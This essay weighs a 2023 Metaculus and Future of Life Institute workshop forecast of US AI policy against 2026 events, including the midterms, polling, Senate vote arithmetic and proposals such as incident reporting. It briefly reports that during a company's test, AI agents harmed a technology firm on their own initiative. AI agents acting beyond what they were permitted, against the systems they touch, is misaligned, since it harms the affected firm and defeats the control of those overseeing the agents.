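Participants in the 2023 workshop run by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute expected little meaningful US action on AI before 2027 unless an incident came first. One of their scenarios placed the incident in 2026. In the detailed version Metaculus published, a terrorist cell uses a model roughly as capable as GPT-5 to blackmail politicians in several countries, partly with fabricated recordings. Resignations, suicides and an assassination follow, and the scandal pushes governments towards a treaty banning very large training runs. China signs because its access to chips depends on doing so.

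The real incident of 2026 was quite different from the scenario. During a company's test, AI agents harmed a technology firm on their own initiative, and no foreign enemy was involved. Governments responded with a channel for reporting incidents to each other and a voluntary agreement. In the scenario, China was at least five years behind in AI and had to accept American terms. In December 2026, Wiblin wrote in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that it was entirely possible that China was stealing American models outright.

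The workshop's condition may not have been met. A "moderate catastrophe" counted only if it led a senior official of a permanent member of the Security Council to express concern in public. A break-in at a software company is a weak candidate for a catastrophe, and the first politicians to speak were members of Congress, who don't qualify. But two presidents arguably expressed concern by setting up an incident channel.

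The forecast of inaction looks right so far. By early December Congress had passed no binding safety rules for advanced AI, and a page of unenforceable promises is hardly the meaningful action the organisers had in mind. It is much harder to tell whether an incident makes action more likely. The participants had thought that a moderate catastrophe would raise the chance of limits on computing power from 10 to 30 percent, so an incident followed by no limits is the likely result on either figure. If the same odds applied to 2026, the absence of limits would be 90 percent likely if incidents make no difference and 70 percent likely if they triple the chance of limits, which only weakly favours the view that they make no difference.

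Incidents changed what legislators were willing to propose. Several of the ideas discussed in December, such as compulsory incident reports and a kill switch, respond directly to what happened in July. Associated Press reported that legislators still had no clear consensus on which proposals could become law, or on whether federal rules should override state ones. Some states had started earlier. Before the breach at Hugging Face, Illinois had passed a bill requiring outside audits, so it did not take an incident to prompt legislation there.

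The midterms changed the odds of passing AI laws in 2027. Wiblin, who presents a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives in the new Congress. A bill needs 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster, so the Democrats would need four Republicans, and Wiblin names three who have already led on the issue. But Trump can veto the bill, and overriding him takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so the Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House. Wiblin thinks narrower measures might get that many, especially laws to stop China from stealing AI models, and perhaps whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports to Congress.

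In the first week of December, senators were also questioning Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, over a personal relationship that might have helped powerful chips reach China. Elizabeth Warren took it as proof that technology companies can't police themselves, which gave her an argument for AI laws. Forecasters would not have thought to include a scandal about one executive in a list of indicators.

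### What the public was reacting to

Predictions might also reach governments through public opinion, since politicians who don't follow Metaculus still read polls. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Wiblin cites figures showing that 67 percent thought it was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly, and says that four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slowed development.

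These polls can't separate the effect of predictions from the effect of incidents. AP-NORC asked its questions in the month of Coxon's resignation, less than three months after the breach, when anyone who followed the news had heard of both. The answer "too fast" also doesn't show what people feared. Someone who has lost work to a chatbot or lives beside a new data centre could give the same answer as someone who expects extinction.

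The election figures have the same problem. Hickok and Rotenberg report that more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The question combines AI with data centres, which many people dislike for their effect on electricity bills. Wiblin, who wants Congress to act and so has reason to play the issue up, ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the swing against the Republicans.

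A pollster could learn more from an experiment than from another poll. She could show one randomly chosen group an account of the Hugging Face breach, another a forecast such as the one in Hawley's letter, and a third neither, then ask everyone how much they wanted the government to act. She would have to choose the forecast's format carefully, since the Forecasting Research Institute found that people give very different estimates of extinction risk depending on whether they answer in percentages or odds. Repeating the questions a month later would show whether people remembered the breach or the forecast.

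In early December a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modeled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement and with a budget of at least $1 million. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a halt would give Congress time to write good laws. He expects Republican resistance to collapse suddenly once it starts to weaken, but he didn't give a probability.
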